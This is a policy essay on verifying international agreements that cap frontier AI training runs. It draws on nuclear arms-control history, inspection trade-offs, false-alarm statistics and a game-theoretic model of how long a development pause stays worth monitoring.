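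Leaks are a more serious problem for auditors than for people who work from public records. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person a spy could bribe, and an auditor who visits several companies could carry secrets from one to the next. Companies can make auditors work on company hardware in a secure room and can remove trade secrets from the auditors' reports. These measures have drawbacks, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Whistleblowers can be useful with less information. A tip such as "There is a second cluster in the next valley" gives a verifier somewhere to look without disclosing how the model works.

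Private monitors can also lose their independence over time, even when nobody pays them. They may soften a report to keep their access or because they hope for a job at the company. Assigning auditors by lot and rotating them would help. Using several kinds of monitor would also help, because a company that has won over its auditor could still be exposed by its engineers or by people studying satellite images.

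Private investigators have more freedom in the United States than in China, and nobody has a good answer to this problem. American researchers can study American data centres, sue for documents and publish what they find. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Private monitoring would therefore reveal more about the United States than about China, and American officials might reasonably ask why they should encourage it.

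Much of that information is public with or without an agreement, so discouraging private monitors would gain the United States little. It could instead ask for something in return, such as more inspections in China or private interviews with more Chinese employees. The verifier also has to interpret a lack of reports differently in the two countries. If thousands of people are free to look for a hidden American cluster and nobody finds one, that is some evidence that it doesn't exist, but a lack of reports from China is no reason to think that China is complying if nobody there dares to look.

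## How much verification is enough

Inspectors, power meters and whistleblowers together will still miss some breaches, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In arms control, verification is usually considered adequate if it would reveal any breach large enough to matter while there was still time to respond. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the US Senate a version of this test in 1988. A 1989 US government assessment, cited in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), divides the work into collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating and having countermeasures ready in time.

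In the running example, two states must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one of them secretly starts such a run on 10,000 chips, which takes 290 days. The other has 100,000 chips free and could do the same run in 29 days. If it discovers the secret run by day 261, both states finish together. But if the violator also uses 100,000 chips, the other state would have to discover the run on the first day. A verifier who needs a month to detect a breach is therefore fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second, unless the governments decide they can tolerate being a month behind.

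### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it should accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks failed. They signed a different treaty later that year, which left underground tests legal.

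An invented example shows why seismology couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. If one of the 20 was a nuclear test, three inspections would find it 15% of the time and seven would find it 35% of the time. If five were tests, three inspections would find at least one 60% of the time and seven would do so 92% of the time. A government that worried only about a long series of tests might accept three inspections, while one that feared a single test wouldn't be satisfied with seven.

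People who want to stop an agreement can also exploit real technical problems, by describing one more way to cheat and demanding a check that rules it out. In the debate over the test ban, it was known that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs. Daley expects similar arguments over AI about how large an undeclared run the verifier must be able to detect, and how quickly.

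His remedy is for experts from both sides to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden. They would agree beforehand on what a cheater is assumed to be able to do, disclose who funds the work and have others repeat it. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing and developed methods that the 1996 test ban treaty later adopted, but that took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

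### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both. Their argument goes like this:

1. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals can both gain by limiting their weapons.
2. Each would gain even more by cheating in secret, so each needs a good enough chance of catching the other.
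3. This fear alone can't prevent an agreement, because a state can let inspectors see more and more until its rival is satisfied.
4. But inspectors also see things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race, such as gaps in a base's defences, and the rival can't credibly promise not to use them.
5. There is therefore a minimum of access that the verifier needs and a maximum that the prover can safely allow. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides want one.

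Third, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Any cheating would be caught at once, leaving neither side worse off than if they had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several historical cases:

| What states wanted to limit | Access the verifier needed | What inspectors might have learned | Result |
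|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | None, because spies could see the ships under construction | Nothing | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | Visits to bases and factories | How small Britain's military stocks had become | No agreement |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991–2003 | Presidential palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes | How to overthrow Saddam Hussein | No agreement, then war |
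| American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Any missile site at any time | Secrets about many other weapons | No agreement |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | More limited inspections, with a sensor at one factory to check departing missiles | Much less | Treaty in 1987 |

The missile treaty was possible partly because the United States lowered its demands. American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the new plan, but decided they would still learn enough.

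The Iraqi case is more disputed. Coe and Vaynman rely on later research that found plenty of evidence that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his life. It found no evidence for the common belief that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

States can reach a deal that was impossible for years once they find a less intrusive way to check it, as with the missile treaty, or can see more from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had improved. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as from a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may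 then want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that expect deception may take a chance on one with intensive verification.

### Where AI data centres fit

How much access a verifier needs, and how much that access reveals, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies, considering whether an observer can distinguish the military version of each from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Widespread use makes inspections riskier because inspectors will see other things that depend on the same technology or are in the same building.

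| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| They look alike | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. A verifier would have to examine the inner workings of a military AI system to distinguish it from a civilian one, and states would refuse because those details might reveal much more than whether they were complying. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

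Their prediction is about military uses of AI, but a rule about the size of training runs doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is military. Their study also left out components and means of production, so it has no category for a data centre full of chips. Judged by their two questions, counting chips resembles counting warships, because a large cluster is easy to recognise but has many uses. Checking what the chips computed is much closer to the dead zone, because a declared run and a secret one look the same from outside.

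Daley discusses an agreement almost identical to the running example and lists what an inspector might learn while checking compliance. A single cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Its records could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading developer organises its work.

Inspections would expose fewer secrets if states moved secret work away from the inspected sites. Nuclear inspections are tolerable partly because a power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that they feared for anything outside the civilian nuclear programme. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where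 possible. But the agreement would still have to cover military data centres, because otherwise a state could do undeclared training there.

### Can secrecy-preserving checks solve the problem?

Engineers can challenge the fourth step of Coe and Vaynman's argument. A sealed cluster that releases only a pass or a fail, or a proof that keeps a model's weights secret, could raise assurance without revealing much else to the rival. The missile sensor of 1987 was a simple example. It showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

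Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party that reported only on compliance would in principle remove the conflict. In practice, both states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a third party, but the CIA reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreements easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

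Daley argues that even very narrow reports become revealing when a rival combines them. A series of totals could show how often a developer runs experiments, and patterns in chip availability could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also compare these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and chip shipments, and store everything until it had a better AI system for the analysis.

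A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little. But if each of 20 sites reported every hour whether any training was under way, the verifier would have 175,200 answers after a year. From these, it could probably tell when a new model was coming and which sites stopped training during a military crisis, without seeing any weights or data.

This can start a vicious circle. A state that fears such analysis provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better analytical software makes violations easier to find but also makes each report more revealing, so improving monitoring can make an agreement less likely.

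Daley proposes testing a monitoring system for "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and that the inspected state can check that this has happened. To apply the test, the parties would:

- agree on what a spy might know and be able to do
- measure what the system reveals beyond compliance, including after many requests and in combination with other data
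- limit how long the verifier keeps the data
- give the inspected state records that show what the verifier collected, kept and passed on

The sealed cluster does well on the last point, because the prover can see everything that leaves it. Nvidia's location software would do badly in an agreement with China, since Chinese officials couldn't check what Nvidia did with the data. Neither has gone through the whole test. Researchers have measured such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state. The test also can't limit what a state learns from its own satellites and spies.

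Filtering reports to reveal less can delay detection. If the 20 sites sent one combined report a month, the rival would learn much less about each site, but a 29-day run could finish before the report arrived. Combined weekly reports might be a reasonable compromise. The verifier would receive 52 answers a year instead of 175,200 and could still act with most of the run remaining.

### What to do about an ambiguous alarm

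An alarm rarely proves a violation. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, how to challenge a suspicious finding quickly and which penalties follow. Suppose power readings suggest undeclared training on 5,000 chips. The agreement might prescribe these steps:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, and the state has two days to give one. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for this, but that is a third of the time the example run takes.
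2. By day five, the verifier compares the explanation with the recorded traffic and re-runs a sample of the declared work.
3. If the records don't support the explanation, the state stops the 5,000 chips and preserves their logs and memory.
4. By day ten, inspectors visit the racks under managed access.
5. A panel that both states helped to choose decides whether the evidence proves a breach, disproves it or leaves the matter open.
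6. The penalty depends on the size of the breach and the strength of the evidence.

The temporary halt keeps the suspected run from finishing while the two sides argue. At $2.50 per chip per hour, stopping 5,000 chips for a week costs only $2.1 million, which the verifier could repay if the alarm turned out to be false. The halt should apply only to the suspicious chips, because stopping all 100,000 would cost $42 million and a rival might raise alarms just to slow the other side down.

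Partial penalties let governments respond to a minor or uncertain breach. If ending the agreement were the only penalty, they would either ignore such a breach or end the agreement over it. Daley suggests extra inspections or a temporary loss of access to the other country's market. An unresolved finding might justify the inspections but not the trade penalty. The penalties also have to outweigh what a state gains from the breach, or it will accept them and breach the agreement anyway.

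A host's refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret, as it was in Iraq. The agreement should let the host answer the inspectors' questions another way, perhaps by sending the records to the sealed cluster. If the host refuses every alternative, the chips should stay off. The verifier can then keep a suspicious run from finishing without knowing why the host refused.

### How false alarms can wreck an agreement

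In August 1997, American officials suspected that a tremor in the Arctic was a secret Russian nuclear test, less than a year after both countries had signed the comprehensive test ban. Seismologists traced the tremor to the seabed more than 100 kilometres from the Russian test site. The American government didn't accept until November that it hadn't been a nuclear explosion, which gave the treaty's opponents months to use the suspicion against the treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty two years later, partly because of doubts about verification.

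An AI agreement could produce such disputes often. Suppose the two states have 40 declared sites between them, and each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. That would produce about five false alarms a year, far fewer than the thousands an hour that Kimpson's power monitor could produce if it ran separately on every chip. But if every alarm ended the agreement, it would last three months on average, even if both states were perfectly honest.

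Most alarms would be false if cheating were rare, as it would be if governments monitored home computers. Suppose 40 of 40,000 monthly reports come from sites that are cheating, and the system flags 90% of those reports and about 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 36 reports and wrongly flag about 400, so only about 8% of alarms would be real.

If the verifier then applied a second, equally accurate check to the flagged reports, about 32 real breaches and four false alarms would remain, so a report flagged by both checks would be a real breach 89% of the time. But this figure holds only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A software update that changed both the power use and the network traffic might cause errors in both.

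False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a state that cheats has a 90% chance of being punished and an honest state has a 30% chance, cheating adds only 60 percentage points to the risk. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model. They say a modest number wouldn't change the model's conclusions, but more would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

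### The agreement clock

The time available to find a breach can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies an agreement in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but keep building data centres. In his scenario, one country starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

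Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that waits before cheating starts with the same model but many more chips, and catches up faster. After 24 months of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The visible gap between the countries would be unchanged, but the leader would have less than half as much time to discover the breach and respond as it had at the start of the pause.

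Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. He gives each country these values for the possible outcomes:

- Both pause: 2.5
- It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time: 3.2
- Both race: 1.0

A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in a race. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth 3.2 - 2.2p on average, which is no better than complying once p reaches 32%. In the model, monitoring that would produce m findings a month against a cheat has this chance of catching it within w months:

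1 - e^(-mw)

This reaches 32% when m x w is about 0.383. If 12 months are available (w = 12), m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. If only 6 months are available, m has to be about 0.064. Each country pays 27 x m for monitoring and gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
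|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worth its cost between months 18 and 24, and Gan puts the date at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of the planned 36. If it cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't sign. Either a two-month delay in responding or computing power that doubles every three months would bring the date forward to month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost.

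Gan says he chose the values behind these dates for illustration. The general result is more robust because it doesn't depend on those values, only on a fixed gap and a growing stock of chips. But it assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that failed to notice the cheating would still reach the most advanced level first after the pause ended. The timing therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

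The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspections reveal. Including either would probably shorten the agreement. If revealing secrets hurt each country as much as paying for the monitoring, the total burden would double, and with Gan's figures there would be no agreement.

His standard of adequacy is also lower than many governments would accept, since deterring a rational rival takes much less monitoring than reassuring a nervous public. At a 32% chance of detection, cheating isn't worthwhile for a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that tried it anyway would have a 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10%, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, which would cost each of them 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5.

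The running example has no pause, but hidden work raises a similar problem. At present, an undeclared run using 8% of the 100,000-chip cluster would take about a year. If the cluster's computing power doubled every six months, then after a year 8% of it could finish the same run in three months. A verifier whose margin of error stayed at 8% would have to work four times as fast to catch the run before it finished.

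The states could tighten the detection standard each year or let the agreement expire before the time became too short. Gan also finds that a verified promise to do the same amount of safety research would make his agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because it makes pausing more valuable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. He warns that developers who expected the limits to end would use the time to prepare, so monitoring might be hardest just before the end date.

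Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre, so members would have time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building one.

### Are the tools the obstacle?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the most optimistic of the detailed assessments. It estimates that data-centre rules could be verifiable after about five years of serious effort, even under the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train a model at many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military work. But it expects verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after five years.

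Baker and colleagues at RAND put more stress on how much research is still needed before the checks can resist cheating. The two judgements are compatible, since the Oxford report describes what a large programme could achieve and the RAND report describes how far the tools are from withstanding a determined state. Miles Brundage co-wrote both, although the Oxford authors don't all endorse every claim in theirs. The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone will make the effort. More than a year after the Oxford report, the pilots involved a few racks of chips.

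Other sceptics think better tools wouldn't help. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, and the rivalry as a contest over chips, factories, talent and energy. The article is right that inspectors can't count AI itself, but they can count the chips that countries are competing over. Its stronger point is that a country has little reason to limit an industrial race it expects to win.

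Daley accepts this and says verification can't create a shared interest where none exists. If the leading state believes a large enough lead would be permanent, it won't want to warn its rival about its training runs. An agreement to declare training runs makes sense only if neither side is sure that it would win or that a lead would last.

Gan's model suggests that an agreement's viability depends on both the risk from a race and the cost of monitoring. In one version, he replaces his chosen risks with simulated ones, in which a race between the two countries has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe. Pausing then adds so little benefit that the agreement is viable for only the first 0.1 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 5.3 months. When the risk from a race is 80%, the agreement is viable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It can't start earlier because the leader would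 be too afraid of a race to respond to cheating, and the follower would know it.
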